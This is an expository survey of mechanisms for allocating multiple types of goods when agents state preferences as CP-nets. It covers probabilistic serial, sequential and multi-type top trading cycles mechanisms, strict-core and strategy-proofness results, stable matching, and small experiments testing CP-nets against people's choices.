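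Stochastic dominance is a lenient test when the order is partial. Suppose an agent ranks houses and cars separately. Half shares of the best and worst bundles then dominate half shares of the two mixed bundles, because the only set U(x) containing both mixed bundles is the set of all four. An agent who dislikes extremes could still prefer the mixed bundles.

The guarantees for MPS don't depend on this leniency. Guo, Sikdar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Probabilistic Serial Mechanism for Multi-Type Resource Allocation* that MPS is sd-efficient and sd-envy-free for agents with linear orders. With acyclic CP-nets, MPS produces the same shares for every linear extension, so both properties hold whichever extension is the agent's true order.

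Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Multi resource allocation with partial preferences*, extend the three mechanisms to problems in which agents may receive several items that are not divided into types, by converting these problems into the one-item-per-type form. They also introduce bundle nets, another class of partial orders for which MRP and MPS keep all the properties of the original single-type mechanisms. Neither this class nor the class of acyclic CP-nets contains the other.

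### Whole items and lotteries

With a single type of good, a designer can always turn shares into a lottery over whole allocations, by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem. With two types, this is not always possible. In the students' MPS assignment, student 3 has a 1/9 share of (t1, d2). If student 3 received that whole bundle, student 1 or 2 would have to take d1 with t2 or t3. But they have shares of d1 only in combination with t1, so no lottery over whole allocations gives the students these shares.

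Guo and colleagues prove that if agents may report any linear order, no mechanism can be both sd-efficient and sd-envy-free and always produce a lottery over whole allocations. One of the two orders in their proof doesn't satisfy any acyclic CP-net, but an example that Wang and colleagues use to show the limits of MPS leads to the same conclusion for acyclic CP-nets. In this example, there is one portion each of rice, wheat, water and milk to divide between two families. Both families prefer rice to wheat, whatever the drink. Family 1 prefers water with rice and milk with wheat, while family 2 prefers milk with rice and water with wheat.

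In every whole allocation, exactly one family gets the right drink for its food. For example, if family 1 gets rice with water, family 2 is left with wheat and milk, though it prefers water with wheat. Both families prefer every meal with rice to every meal with wheat, so sd-envy-freeness requires each to get the rice with probability 1/2. If they could divide the portions, both could always have the right drink. Family 1 would get half a meal of rice with water and half a meal of wheat with milk, and family 2 would get half a meal of rice with milk and half a meal of wheat with water. These shares dominate every envy-free lottery for both families.

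This impossibility depends on a demanding standard that compares lotteries with a division the families couldn't carry out with whole items. If we compare only lotteries over whole allocations, switching from an envy-free lottery to another can't make one family better off without making the other worse off. A designer with indivisible goods may reasonably accept an envy-free lottery.

Guo and colleagues instead restrict the preferences. Their mechanism, lexicographic probabilistic serial (LexiPS), requires a separable CP-net and an importance order from each agent, and the importance orders may differ. It runs in p phases, each lasting one unit of time. Every agent eats its favourite remaining items of its most important type in the first phase, those of its second most important type in the second phase, and so on. The mechanism then treats an agent's shares of different types as independent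 probabilities and multiplies them to get a probability for each bundle.

The importance orders matter when agents disagree about them. Suppose two agents both prefer house h1 to h2 and car k1 to k2, but agent 1 cares more about the house and agent 2 more about the car. If the designer divides each type separately, each agent has a 1/4 chance of each bundle. Both would gain if agent 1 traded its chance of h2 with k1 for agent 2's chance of h1 with k2. The CP-nets don't rank these two bundles against each other, so the gain can't be seen from the tables alone. LexiPS gives h1 to agent 1 and k1 to agent 2 in the first phase, then k2 to agent 1 and h2 to agent 2 in the second.

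LexiPS is sd-efficient and sd-envy-free for these preferences and always produces a lottery over whole allocations. It is also weakly sd-strategy-proof if the agents report their importance orders truthfully, but an agent can gain by lying about importance. Suppose two agents prefer the first item of each of three types, A, B and C. Agent 1 has the importance order A, B, C, and agent 2 has C, A, B. If both are honest, agent 2 gets the first item of type C and the second items of types A and B. If agent 2 reports A, C, B instead, it still gets the first item of type C and also has an even chance of getting the first item of type A.

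Guo, Sikdar and colleagues (2022) note in *Designing Efficient and Fair Mechanisms for Multi-Type Resource Allocation* that MPS doesn't have this weakness. With the same lexicographic preferences, it is weakly sd-strategy-proof even if agents can lie about importance, but the goods must be divisible.

### One type after another

Sometimes a different office allocates each type, as when one university department assigns topics and another assigns rooms. *Sequential Mechanisms for Multi-type Resource Allocation* studies offices that act one after another, each with its own mechanism. The main results assume that all agents have the same importance order, that the offices act in this order, and that each agent's full preference is the lexicographic extension of its CP-net.

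Under these assumptions, the combined mechanism is efficient exactly when every office's mechanism is efficient. The same holds for non-bossiness and neutrality, among other properties. The combined mechanism is strategy-proof if each office's mechanism is strategy-proof and also non-bossy. Without non-bossiness, a student might change the topics other students receive while keeping the same topic. The others would then want different dates, and the student might get a better one.

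The common importance order allows more mechanisms than Mackin and Xia's theorem does. Under it, a mechanism is strategy-proof, neutral and non-bossy (in a version of the condition that concerns the more important types) exactly when it consists of one serial dictatorship per type. The order of the agents can differ from type to type. Suppose all three students had the tables of students 1 and 2. With the order 1, 2, 3 for both types, they would get (t1, d1), (t2, d3) and (t3, d2). If they chose dates in the reverse order, student 3 would get d3 instead of d2, which would partly make up for choosing a topic last.

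If neutrality is not required, the mechanism for dates can depend on who received which topic. For example, the student with the hardest topic could choose a date first. This arrangement, called a conditional rule net, has the same structure as a CP-net, but its tables contain mechanisms instead of rankings.

If the agents have different importance orders, an agent may no longer do best by choosing honestly. Suppose agent 1 cares more about the house and wants car k1 with house h1 but k2 with h2. Agent 2 cares more about the car, and prefers k2 to k1 and h1 to h2. Agent 2 has first choice of house, and then agent 1 has first choice of car. If agent 2 honestly takes h1, agent 1 gets h2 and takes k2, which leaves k1 for agent 2. If agent 2 takes h2 instead, agent 1 gets h1 and takes k1, so agent 2 gets k2, the car it prefers. Deciding whether such an opportunity exists is NP-complete, which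 may discourage some agents, although it is easy in small cases like this one.

The allocation can also be inefficient. Suppose two agents both prefer house h1 to h2 and car k1 to k2. Agent 1 picks first among the houses and agent 2 picks first among the cars, so agent 1 gets h1 with k2 and agent 2 gets h2 with k1. If agent 1 cares more about the car and agent 2 more about the house, both would gain by swapping bundles. An allocator who has only the CP-nets can't detect this, but can avoid it by letting each agent pick a whole bundle at once.

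## Exchanging goods and matching two sides

When agents already own goods, an allocator needs to know whether each agent prefers the bundle it would get from a trade to the one it has, but an acyclic CP-net may not rank the two. In the earlier example, both agents prefer house h1 to h2 and car k1 to k2. Suppose agent 1 owns h1 and k2, and agent 2 owns h2 and k1. Swapping only the houses would leave agent 1 with the worst bundle, h2 and k2, and swapping only the cars would leave agent 2 with it, so only a swap of whole bundles can help both.

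As before, both agents gain from this swap if agent 1 cares more about cars and agent 2 more about houses. If the importance orders were reversed, both would lose, even though their CP-nets would be unchanged. An allocator who guesses the importance orders may therefore miss a good trade or, worse, carry out one that makes both agents lose. A serial dictatorship doesn't need to compare these bundles, but it ignores who owns what.

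### Trading one type of good

Top trading cycles, the standard mechanism for exchange, handles a single type of good and needs only each agent's ranking of the items. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf introduced this kind of market in 1974, with houses as the goods. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) credits the mechanism to David Gale.

Each agent points to the owner of its favourite house, who may be the agent itself. If we follow the pointing from any agent, we eventually reach someone we have already visited, so there is always at least one cycle. Everyone in a cycle takes the house they point to and leaves the market. The remaining agents repeat this with the remaining houses until nobody is left.

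Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own h1, h2 and h3. Agent 1 ranks them h2 ≻ h3 ≻ h1, agent 2 ranks them h3 ≻ h2 ≻ h1, and agent 3 ranks them h2 ≻ h1 ≻ h3. Agents 1 and 3 both point to agent 2, who points to agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 therefore swap houses, and agent 1 keeps h1.

This result is in the strict core, the set of allocations that no group of agents blocks. A group blocks an allocation if they could redistribute the goods they originally owned among themselves so that at least one of them is better off and none is worse off. Allocations in the strict core are efficient because the group can be everyone, and individually rational (no agent ends up with something worse than it started with) because the group can be a single agent.

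Agents in the first cycle get their favourite houses. Agents in a later cycle could do better only with a house that left in an earlier cycle, and the agents in that earlier cycle would lose by giving it up. No other allocation is in the strict core, because the agents in the first cycle it doesn't carry out could block it by trading among themselves. An agent can't gain by misreporting its preferences, because the houses it prefers to the one it gets leave in cycles that form whatever it reports.

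In 1994, Ma proved that with strict rankings, top trading cycles is the only mechanism that is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof. *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* (2024) strengthens this theorem by replacing strategy-proofness with a weaker condition.

### Why several types are harder

With several types, the strict core can be empty. Suppose agent 1 owns h1 and k1, agent 2 owns h2 and k2, and agent 3 owns h3 and k3. They have these acyclic CP-nets:

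| Agent | Houses | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h2 ≻ h3 ≻ h1 | k1 ≻ k2 ≻ k3 |
| 2 | h2 ≻ h1 ≻ h3 given k3; h1 ≻ h2 ≻ h3 given k1 or k2 | k3 ≻ k2 ≻ k1 |
| 3 | h1 ≻ h3 ≻ h2 | k3 ≻ k2 ≻ k1 given h1; k2 ≻ k3 ≻ k1 given h2 or h3 |

Agent 1 cares more about the car and won't give up k1. Agent 3 cares more about the house and won't accept h2. Agent 2 dislikes h3 so much that it would rather keep its own bundle than take h3 with any car. These conditions leave six individually rational allocations, and some group blocks each of them:

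| Trades in the allocation | How a group blocks it |
|---|---|
| None | Agents 1 and 2 swap houses |
| 1 and 2 swap houses | Agents 2 and 3 swap cars instead |
| 2 and 3 swap cars | Agents 1 and 3 swap houses instead |
| 1 and 3 swap houses | Agents 1 and 2 swap houses instead |
| 1 and 2 swap houses; 2 and 3 swap cars | Agents 2 and 3 swap only the cars |
| 1 and 3 swap houses; 2 and 3 swap cars | Agents 1 and 3 swap only the houses |

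In the last two rows, one member of the group gains and the other keeps the same bundle. Feng (2023) explains in *Analysis of Multiple-Type Housing Markets* that this happens because an agent can exchange its house with one group and its car with another. With only one type of good, each agent takes part in only one trade.

Now suppose agent 2 cares more about the car in every case, so it would accept h3 to get k3. Its CP-net hasn't changed, but the strict core now contains an allocation that gives h2 and k1 to agent 1, h3 and k3 to agent 2, and h1 and k2 to agent 3. So the allocator can't tell from the tables alone whether a stable allocation exists.

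Konishi, Quint and Wako showed in 2001 that the strict core can be empty even if each agent adds up separate values for its house and its car. The problem can therefore arise even when preferences over one type of good don't depend on the other.

### Top trading cycles with several types

Sikdar, Adalı and Xia, in *Mechanism Design for Multi-Type Housing Markets*, avoid empty cores by assuming that each agent's true ranking is a lexicographic extension of its CP-net. The importance orders, like the CP-nets, may differ from agent to agent. Their mechanism, multi-type top trading cycles (MTTC), repeats the following steps:

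1. Each agent finds the most important type from which it has not yet received an item, and points to its favourite remaining item of that type.
2. Each remaining item points to its original owner.
3. In every cycle, each agent receives the item it points to, and the mechanism removes those items.

The agents stay in the market until they have one item of each type. A cycle may include both houses and cars, so an agent can give up a house for a car and receive a house in a later round. An agent receives one item for each one it gives up, so any agent with an item left to give still needs one. Following the arrows therefore never leads to a dead end, and every round has a cycle.

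With an acyclic CP-net, the importance order puts parents first, so a single row of the agent's table is enough to determine where the agent points at each step of the mechanism.

In the opening example, if agent 1 cares more about cars and agent 2 cares more about houses, agent 1 points to k1 and agent 2 points to h1. They exchange these two items in the first round and the other two in the second. If the importance orders are reversed, each agent points to an item it already owns, and they do not trade.

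The main example in the paper has three agents, who again own (h1, k1), (h2, k2) and (h3, k3), and who all care more about houses. Agent 1's favourite house is h2, agent 2's is h3, and agent 3's is h1. Agents 1 and 3 rank the cars k3 ≻ k1 ≻ k2, and agent 2 likes k2 best. The mechanism takes three rounds:

| Round | Cycles | Items received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three agents trade houses | h2 to agent 1, h3 to agent 2, h1 to agent 3 |
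| 2 | Agents 2 and 3 each point to their own car | k2 to agent 2, k3 to agent 3 |
| 3 | Agent 1 points to its own car | k1 to agent 1 |

Agent 1 also points to k3 in the second round, but agent 3 keeps that car, so agent 1 gets its second choice.

Each round assigns at least one of the np items, so there are at most np rounds, or 20 for ten agents and two types. Finding an agent's favourite remaining item takes time proportional to n, and Sikdar, Adalı and Xia give a total running time of O(n²p).

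### Why the result is in the strict core

The proof resembles the argument for one type. If some group could block the result by redistributing its own goods, there must be a first round in which the mechanism departs from the group's plan, either by giving a member a different item or giving a member's item to a different agent.

If a member receives a different item under the plan, it must be better than the item of the same type that the mechanism assigns. The member's items of more important types are the same in both allocations, so with lexicographic preferences a worse item would make the member worse off overall. But the mechanism gives each agent its favourite remaining item, so the better item must have gone to someone else in an earlier round. This contradicts the choice of the first departure.

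In the other case, a member's item goes to an outsider. The cycle then contains both members and outsiders, so some member in it receives an outsider's item. The group's plan uses only its members' items, so that member receives a different item under the plan, and the first argument applies.

The argument fails without lexicographic preferences, because a better house could then make up for a worse car. If agent 2 in the empty-core example won't accept h3, MTTC still gives agent 2 h3 and k3, because MTTC assumes that k3 matters more.

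### A safer version with one common order

If all agents have the same importance order, the mechanism amounts to running top trading cycles once for each type. The agents trade houses and then rank the cars given the houses they received.

In this version, no agent ends up worse off, even if the allocator is wrong about what matters more to that agent, provided that the common order places parents before the variables they affect in every agent's CP-net. Each agent enters the house trade with its own house and can do no worse than keep it. The same holds for cars, given the agent's new house. Every change is therefore an improving flip, so the final bundle is at least as good as the original one in every linear order that satisfies the agent's CP-net.

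The general mechanism doesn't offer this protection. In the opening example, if the allocator has the importance orders backwards, it carries out the swap and leaves both agents worse off. The safer version never makes that swap, even when both agents want it.

### Lying about importance

MTTC is group strategy-proof if agents can't misreport their importance orders, meaning that no group can falsify its preference tables so that some members gain and none lose. The mechanism is also non-bossy.

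An agent may gain by lying about importance. In the three-agent example, agent 1 receives h2 and k1. If it claims to care more about cars, it points to k3 in the first round, while agent 3 points to h1, and they exchange these items. In the second round, agent 1 points to h2, agent 2 to h3 and agent 3 to k1, which forms another cycle. Agent 1 ends up with h2 and k3, its favourite bundle, and agent 3 gets k1 instead of k3. Both allocations are in the strict core, so the strict core can contain more than one allocation when there are several types.

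No other efficient mechanism can fix this without sacrificing individual rationality. *Mechanism Design for Multi-Type Housing Markets* proves that, with at least three agents and two types, no mechanism is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof, even if all the preferences are separable and lexicographic. In the proof, each agent again owns one house and one car with its own number:

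| Agent | More important type | Houses | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | House | h2 ≻ h1 ≻ h3 | k1 ≻ k3 ≻ k2 |
| 2 | Car | h3 ≻ h2 ≻ h1 | k2 best |
| 3 | House | h1 ≻ h3 ≻ h2 | k1 ≻ k3 ≻ k2 |

Only two allocations are both efficient and individually rational. In both, agent 1 gets h2, agent 2 gets h3 with k2, and agent 3 gets h1. They differ only in whether agent 1 or agent 3 gets k1, the car both agents prefer.

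If the mechanism gives k1 to agent 3, agent 1 can claim that cars matter more to it. Under that claim, h2 with k3 is worse than agent 1's original bundle, so the mechanism has to give it k1. If the mechanism gives k1 to agent 1, agent 3 can claim that cars matter more and that it prefers h3 to h1. Then h1 with k3 appears worse than agent 3's original bundle, so the mechanism has to give agent 3 the better car. Whichever allocation the mechanism chooses, one of the two agents gains by lying.

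The condition on importance orders is therefore hard to meet. It holds if the allocator can observe what matters to each agent, or if everyone knows that all agents share an order. A CP-net whose arrows allow only one importance order doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, because the agent reports the arrows too.

Feng's thesis examines what happens when agents do act strategically. Feng considers sets of reports from which no group can deviate so that some member gains and none loses. If the mechanism always selects from the strict core of the reported preferences, as MTTC does, any such set of reports leads to an allocation in the strict core of the true preferences. However, some strict core allocations can't arise this way, and Feng leaves open whether such a set of reports always exists.

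### Checking a proposed allocation

The mechanism finds a strict core allocation quickly, but checking whether a given allocation is in the strict core is coNP-complete, even with two types of goods, separable lexicographic preferences and the same importance order for everyone. With a single type, the check takes polynomial time.

A blocking group is easy to verify but hard to find, because there are so many possible groups. *Mechanism Design for Multi-Type Housing Markets* shows this difficulty by translating logical formulas into markets. Each variable in the formula becomes two chains of agents, one for "true" and one for "false", and each clause becomes one more agent. The agents' preferences over the first type of item ensure that a blocking group contains exactly one chain for each variable. A clause's agent can gain an item of the second type only by trading with an agent whose chain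 makes that clause true. A blocking group therefore exists exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula.

Deciding whether a market has a strict core allocation is NP-hard when some preferences are not lexicographic. If all of them are lexicographic, MTTC always finds one.

In 2019, Sikdar and colleagues extended the mechanism to the markets with acceptable bundles mentioned earlier. It still selects from the strict core when preferences satisfy a weaker restriction called CMI-trees, which generalises several common preference languages.

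### Trading type by type or in whole bundles

Economists have studied two simpler extensions of top trading cycles. The typewise mechanism runs a separate market for each type. It needs separable preferences but no importance orders, so separable CP-nets contain all the information it uses. The bundle mechanism lets agents trade only their whole original bundles. It works for any strict preferences, and each agent has to rank only the original bundles. With ten agents and two types, that is ten bundles instead of 100.

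Feng compares the mechanisms in a market where the agents rank the houses as in the earlier one-type example. Agent 1 ranks the cars k3 ≻ k2 ≻ k1, agent 2 ranks them k1 ≻ k2 ≻ k3, and agent 3 ranks them k1 ≻ k3 ≻ k2. Agent 2 cares more about cars and the others more about houses. The three mechanisms give different results, shown here with each bundle's place in the agent's ranking of all nine:

| Mechanism | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
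|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | h1, k1 (9th) | h2, k2 (5th) | h3, k3 (8th) |
| MTTC | h2, k3 (1st) | h3, k1 (1st) | h1, k2 (6th) |
| Typewise | h1, k3 (7th) | h3, k2 (4th) | h2, k1 (1st) |
| Bundle | h2, k2 (2nd) | h1, k1 (3rd) | h3, k3 (8th) |

Every agent does better under MTTC than under the bundle mechanism. The typewise result is best for agent 3, but it is not in the strict core because agents 1 and 2 would both gain by swapping their original bundles.

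The typewise and bundle mechanisms are strategy-proof, but MTTC is not when agents can lie about importance. *Characterizing the typewise top-trading-cycles mechanism for multiple-type housing markets* (2024) proves that, for separable preferences, only the typewise mechanism is individually rational, strategy-proof, non-bossy and unanimous. Unanimity means that if all agents can have their favourite bundles at once, they get them. Klaus, Feng and Klijn also report that when agents may have any strict ranking of the bundles, no mechanism is unanimous, individually rational and strategy-proof.

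Feng (2023), in *Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets*, studies how much efficiency is compatible with strategy-proofness and individual rationality. For separable preferences, only the typewise mechanism has both properties and leaves no mutually beneficial exchange in which each agent trades one item. If the designer instead wants to leave no two agents who would both gain by swapping their whole bundles, and also requires group strategy-proofness, only the bundle mechanism qualifies.

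The two goals conflict. The typewise mechanism makes no trade in the opening example, because agent 1 already has the better house and agent 2 the better car. The bundle mechanism makes the swap if both agents want it. But if two agents each prefer their own house and the other's car, and care more about houses, the bundle mechanism leaves them with what they have, although swapping only the cars would help both.

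Agents might also swap goods before the mechanism starts, hoping for a better result. Feng (2023), in *Endowments-swapping-proofness and Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets*, shows that the bundle mechanism prevents two agents from gaining by swapping whole bundles in advance, and that the typewise mechanism prevents them from gaining by swapping goods of a single type. Requiring a mechanism to prevent gains from every possible advance swap leads to an impossibility result.

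An allocator may also be able to work with a partial order directly. *The strong core of housing markets with partial order preferences* (Schlotter and Mendoza-Cadena, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for markets with one type of good, houses, where agents need not compare every pair. The algorithm finds an allocation in the strong core, also called the strict core, or determines that there is none. If agents trade only whole bundles, each original bundle can be treated as a house, and a CP-net supplies the partial order. The allocator then doesn't need a linear extension, but the strong core may be empty.

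### Matching two sides

In two-sided matching, both sides have preferences, as when hospitals with one post each hire doctors. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their current partners. The Gale–Shapley algorithm, published in 1962, always finds a stable matching. In each round, every unmatched doctor applies to their favorite hospital among those they haven't tried. Each hospital provisionally accepts its favorite applicant so far and rejects the others.

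The algorithm therefore uses three operations: finding a doctor's best hospital, finding the doctor's next best, and comparing two doctors by a hospital's preferences. Pilotto, Rossi and colleagues (2009), in *Compact Preference Representation in Stable Marriage Problems*, proposed representing preferences with CP-nets when there are too many candidates to rank explicitly. They found that this preserves the desirable properties of the matching without making the procedure much slower.

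With acyclic CP-nets, the forward sweep finds the best partner, and the binary numbers described earlier can be used to find the next best and to compare candidates. Ten yes/no features allow up to 1,024 candidates on each side. Ranking them all explicitly would be unreasonable, but a CP-net's tables can stay short.

A program can work out the full rankings in advance or compute each answer when the algorithm needs it. Brafman and colleagues compare the two approaches for n candidates per side:

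| | Full rankings in advance | Answers on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | "next" n² times for each side | none |
| Time for matching | O(n²) | O(n² log n) |
| Memory | O(n²) | O(n log n) |

The extra factor of log n arises because n candidates need about log₂ n yes/no features, and each operation has to go through them.

In experiments with random acyclic CP-nets of three to ten features, computing answers on demand was faster than preparing both sides' rankings, or even only the proposing side's. On-demand computation took less than a second with ten features. Preparing one side's rankings at that size takes 1,024², or more than a million, "next" operations, while the algorithm may make far fewer proposals than the worst case allows.

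Other preference languages also work if they make these operations easy. *Soft Constraints in Stable Matching Problems*, by De Caro, Pini and colleagues, uses fuzzy constraints, which score a candidate by its least satisfied constraint instead of by a total. Brafman and colleagues prove that with fuzzy constraints, unlike with weighted penalties, a program can find the next candidate in polynomial time if the constraints form a tree and it breaks ties in a suitable order.

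A matching based on linear extensions is stable with respect to the CP-nets. If a doctor and a hospital preferred each other to their assigned matches according to their CP-nets, they would also do so in every linear extension, and the algorithm would not have produced that matching. But the matching may be unstable under their true preferences. Suppose two doctors both prefer hospital P to hospital Q. Doctor A has better grades, doctor B has more experience, and P has ranked grades and experience separately. If the program is set to treat grades as more important, it matches A with P and B with Q. If P actually prefers B, P and B would both rather have each other than their assigned matches.

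A program that works on demand can avoid this mistake by asking P to choose between A and B when both apply. It needs answers only for the open pairs that arise during the matching, and it can add each answer to P's preference graph as an arrow.

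## Judging whether the order represents the agent

A linear order can agree with every row of an agent's CP-net and still misrepresent the agent. The agent may have preferences that no acyclic CP-net can express, or may have filled in the tables wrongly. Even with correct tables, the rule that completes the order can wrongly rank two bundles that the CP-net leaves unordered. To find such errors, the allocator has to compare the order with the agent's choices between whole bundles.

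### Orders that no acyclic network allows

Two yes/no variables, A and B, give four bundles and 4! = 24 linear orders. As noted earlier, 16 of these satisfy some acyclic CP-net and eight do not. The 16 are the orders whose top two bundles differ in one variable, and the eight are those whose top two differ in both. Any of the four bundles can be the best. Of the other three, two differ from it in one variable and one differs in both. The last two bundles can go in either order, so there are 4×2×2 = 16 orders of the first kind and 4×1×2 = 8 of the second.

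The table shows the six orders with ab at the top. Each of the other three bundles heads six orders of the same kinds.

| Orders with ab first | Acyclic network | Total for all four best bundles |
|---|---|---|
| ab ≻ ab' ≻ a'b ≻ a'b' and ab ≻ a'b ≻ ab' ≻ a'b' | no arrows | 8 |
| ab ≻ ab' ≻ a'b' ≻ a'b and ab ≻ a'b ≻ a'b' ≻ ab' | one arrow | 8 |
| ab ≻ a'b' ≻ ab' ≻ a'b and ab ≻ a'b' ≻ a'b ≻ ab' | none | 8 |

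If the top two bundles are ab and ab', the agent prefers a to a' whatever the value of B. A therefore has no parent, and the only possible arrow runs from A to B. If the top two are ab and a'b', the agent prefers a to a' given b, because ab is above a'b, but prefers a' to a given b', because a'b' is above ab'. So B is a parent of A. By the same argument, A is a parent of B, so the graph has a cycle. The diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish has an order of this kind.

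The top two bundles also give a quick test for larger problems. In an acyclic network, every bundle except the best has an improving flip. For the second-best bundle, that flip can only lead to the best one, so the two differ in exactly one variable. If a student's first choice is topic t1 on date d1 and their second is t2 on d2, no acyclic CP-net with separate variables for topic and date fits their preferences, however many topics and dates there are. The allocator then has to merge topic and date into one variable or accept a cyclic network. With more variables or values, a student can pass this test and still have preferences that no acyclic network fits.

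Choosing coarse values for a variable can also hide a preference. Yaman and desJardins describe someone who prefers earlier meetings and likes to meet in the conference room in the morning and in the office in the afternoon. Dividing the day into morning and afternoon reduces nine starting hours to two values, but the agent then cannot state that 8 am is better than 11 am.

### How a lexicographic order distorts trade-offs

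Suppose an agent values three houses at 10, 9 and 0 and three cars at 10, 5 and 0, and the value of a bundle is the sum:

| | k1 (10) | k2 (5) | k3 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (10) | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| h2 (9) | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| h3 (0) | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The agent's CP-net is separable, with the rankings h1 ≻ h2 ≻ h3 for houses and k1 ≻ k2 ≻ k3 for cars. A lexicographic extension with houses first ranks h1 with k3, worth 10, above h2 with k1, worth 19. One with cars first ranks h3 with k1, worth 10, above h1 with k2, worth 15. The CP-net doesn't order either pair, so the errors come entirely from the importance order.

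The network has nine open pairs, each between a bundle with the better house and one with the better car. The next table shows which of the two the agent prefers:

| Houses | k1 against k2 | k2 against k3 | k1 against k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 against h2 | better car | better car | better car |
| h1 against h3 | better house | better house | equal |
| h2 against h3 | better house | better house | better car |

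Putting houses first gets four of the open pairs right and four wrong, and breaks one tie. Putting cars first gives the same counts, so neither order is better than guessing on these pairs. A house-first order would be correct if the gap between each house and the next were larger than 10, the range of the cars, but here the gaps are 1 and 9.

These errors can leave the agent much worse off after an exchange. Suppose the agent owns h2 and k1, a second agent owns h1 and k3 and cares most about getting k1, and a third agent wants to keep h3 and k2. If the allocator runs multi-type top trading cycles and assumes that the first agent cares more about houses, that agent trades k1 for h1 in the first round. The only car left for it is then k3, so the value of its bundle falls from 19 to 10. When the importance orders are right, the mechanism guarantees that nobody ends up worse off.

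*Mechanism Design for Multi-Type Housing Markets* calls the assumption of lexicographic preferences "very mild", since agents may have different networks and importance orders, and links it to work in cognitive science on how people rank items by several criteria. The paper also notes that earlier work on these markets made a different assumption, that preferences are separable and additive. Additive values can't describe an agent whose ranking of cars depends on the house, and the example shows that a lexicographic order can't describe some agents with additive values. The lexicographic assumption is mild only if agents rarely accept a slightly worse house for a much better car.

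### Experiments with people

Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, argue that researchers should test preference models in controlled experiments as well as on records of past choices. Cleaning such records can introduce bias, correlations in them may not be causal, and people may have chosen in a different context from the one the model is for. Few researchers have run such experiments on CP-nets, and those experiments are small.

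Ζήτης asked 12 people to draw CP-nets of their own preferences over cars for a Greek master's thesis, *Αναπαράσταση πραγματικών προτιμήσεων χρηστών σε δίκτυα προτιμήσεων υπό συνθήκη* (2018). Eleven were aged 18 to 25 and one was 35. The networks had eight two-valued features, such as black or red, classic or modern, and open or hard roof. The participants then saw pictures of 20 cars in all 190 possible pairs and chose one car from each pair. Each pair appeared twice, with the pictures swapped between left and right, and Ζήτης discarded the pair if the participant chose a different car the second time. This removed 313 of the 2,280 pairs across all participants.

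For the remaining 1,967 pairs, a program compared each choice with the participant's network:

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The program could not rank the pair | 1,237 | 63% |
| The network ranked the chosen car higher | 441 | 22% |
| The network ranked the chosen car lower | 289 | 15% |

When the program could rank a pair, the network matched the participant's choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Individual participants' figures ranged from 48 to 84 per cent, and the 35-year-old's was the highest.

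Careless clicking is unlikely to explain so many mismatches. Participants' two answers differed in about 14 per cent of pairs, which is what we would expect if they clicked on the wrong car about 7 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. But at that rate they would make the same mistake twice in only about 0.5 per cent of pairs, or roughly a dozen, far fewer than 289. Most of the mismatches must have another cause, such as networks that didn't describe what the participants wanted.

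Ζήτης suggests several possible causes. The participants may not have understood the arrows. Those who drew more arrows tended to have more mismatches, but with 12 people the correlation of 0.41 could easily be due to chance. Some pictures also appeared repeatedly in choices that contradicted a participant's network, perhaps because people liked or disliked how a car looked for reasons outside the eight features. This is a common weakness of the method. *Making CP-nets More Useful* (2014) points out that researchers generally assume they know all the relevant features in advance.

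The program used in the experiment relied on a method by Dimopoulos and colleagues that may miss some comparisons, so the figures may understate how many pairs the networks ranked. The drawing tool also allowed cycles, so the experiment did not test acyclic networks alone.

Ζήτης also summarises an earlier thesis by Elena Papageorgiou, in which a program learned CP-nets from people's choices. The learned networks predicted people's choices much less accurately than choices in artificial data. Participants who took the test twice didn't always give the same answers, and the predictions improved when Papageorgiou used only the consistent answers.

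### Testing the "all else being equal" reading

People who say they prefer fish to meat may not mean it ceteris paribus. In an experiment by da Silva Neves and Kaci, in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, 30 psychology students ranked eight menus, each with fish or meat, white or red wine, and ice cream or cake. They also compared 31 pairs: the two options for each course, and every pair of menus. From these answers, the researchers worked out between three and seven general preferences per student, such as "meat over fish". They then used four readings of these preferences to predict the student's ranking of the menus:

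| Reading of "fish over meat" | Inconsistent | Average error for favourite menu | Average error for all ranked menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceteris paribus: fish is better if the rest of the menu is the same | 36.6% | 1.5 places | 2.44 places |
| Strong: every fish menu is better than every meat menu | 10% | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Pessimistic: some meat menu is worse than every fish menu | 0% | 0.62 | 2.54 |
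| Optimistic: some fish menu is better than every meat menu | 0% | 0.55 | 2.53 |

Da Silva Neves and Kaci conclude that the optimistic and pessimistic readings are more psychologically plausible. These readings allow exceptions, so someone can prefer fish to meat in general but still prefer poultry to red tuna.

However, the inconsistency figures can't be right under the paper's own definitions. The strong reading includes every comparison in the ceteris paribus reading, so any order that satisfies a student's preferences under the strong reading also satisfies them under the ceteris paribus reading. The ceteris paribus reading therefore can't be inconsistent more often. The percentages correspond to 11 students under the ceteris paribus reading and three under the strong reading, so at least eight of the 11 inconsistencies must have another cause, such as an error in the coding or the algorithm.

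The other measures are also weak evidence against CP-nets. The ceteris paribus reading did worst on the favourite menu but best, by a small margin, on all the ranked menus, and that second measure covers only 19 students. The predictions also depended on a rule that completed each ranking by placing every menu as high or as low as possible. The researchers left a test of CP-nets themselves to future work.

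In *A Simple Experiment to Guide the Design of a Preference Model*, Armengol and Puyol-Gruart (2015) gave five volunteers a list of actors, actresses, directors and genres and asked them to describe their taste in films in their own words. Some answers, such as a ranking of favourite directors, would fit easily into a table, but others would not. One volunteer said that Woody Allen is a good director "most of the time", and ranked Gene Kelly's musicals below Michael Caine's thrillers but above adventure films starring Mia Farrow. That last answer compares films that differ in at least two variables, so no row of a CP-net can record it.

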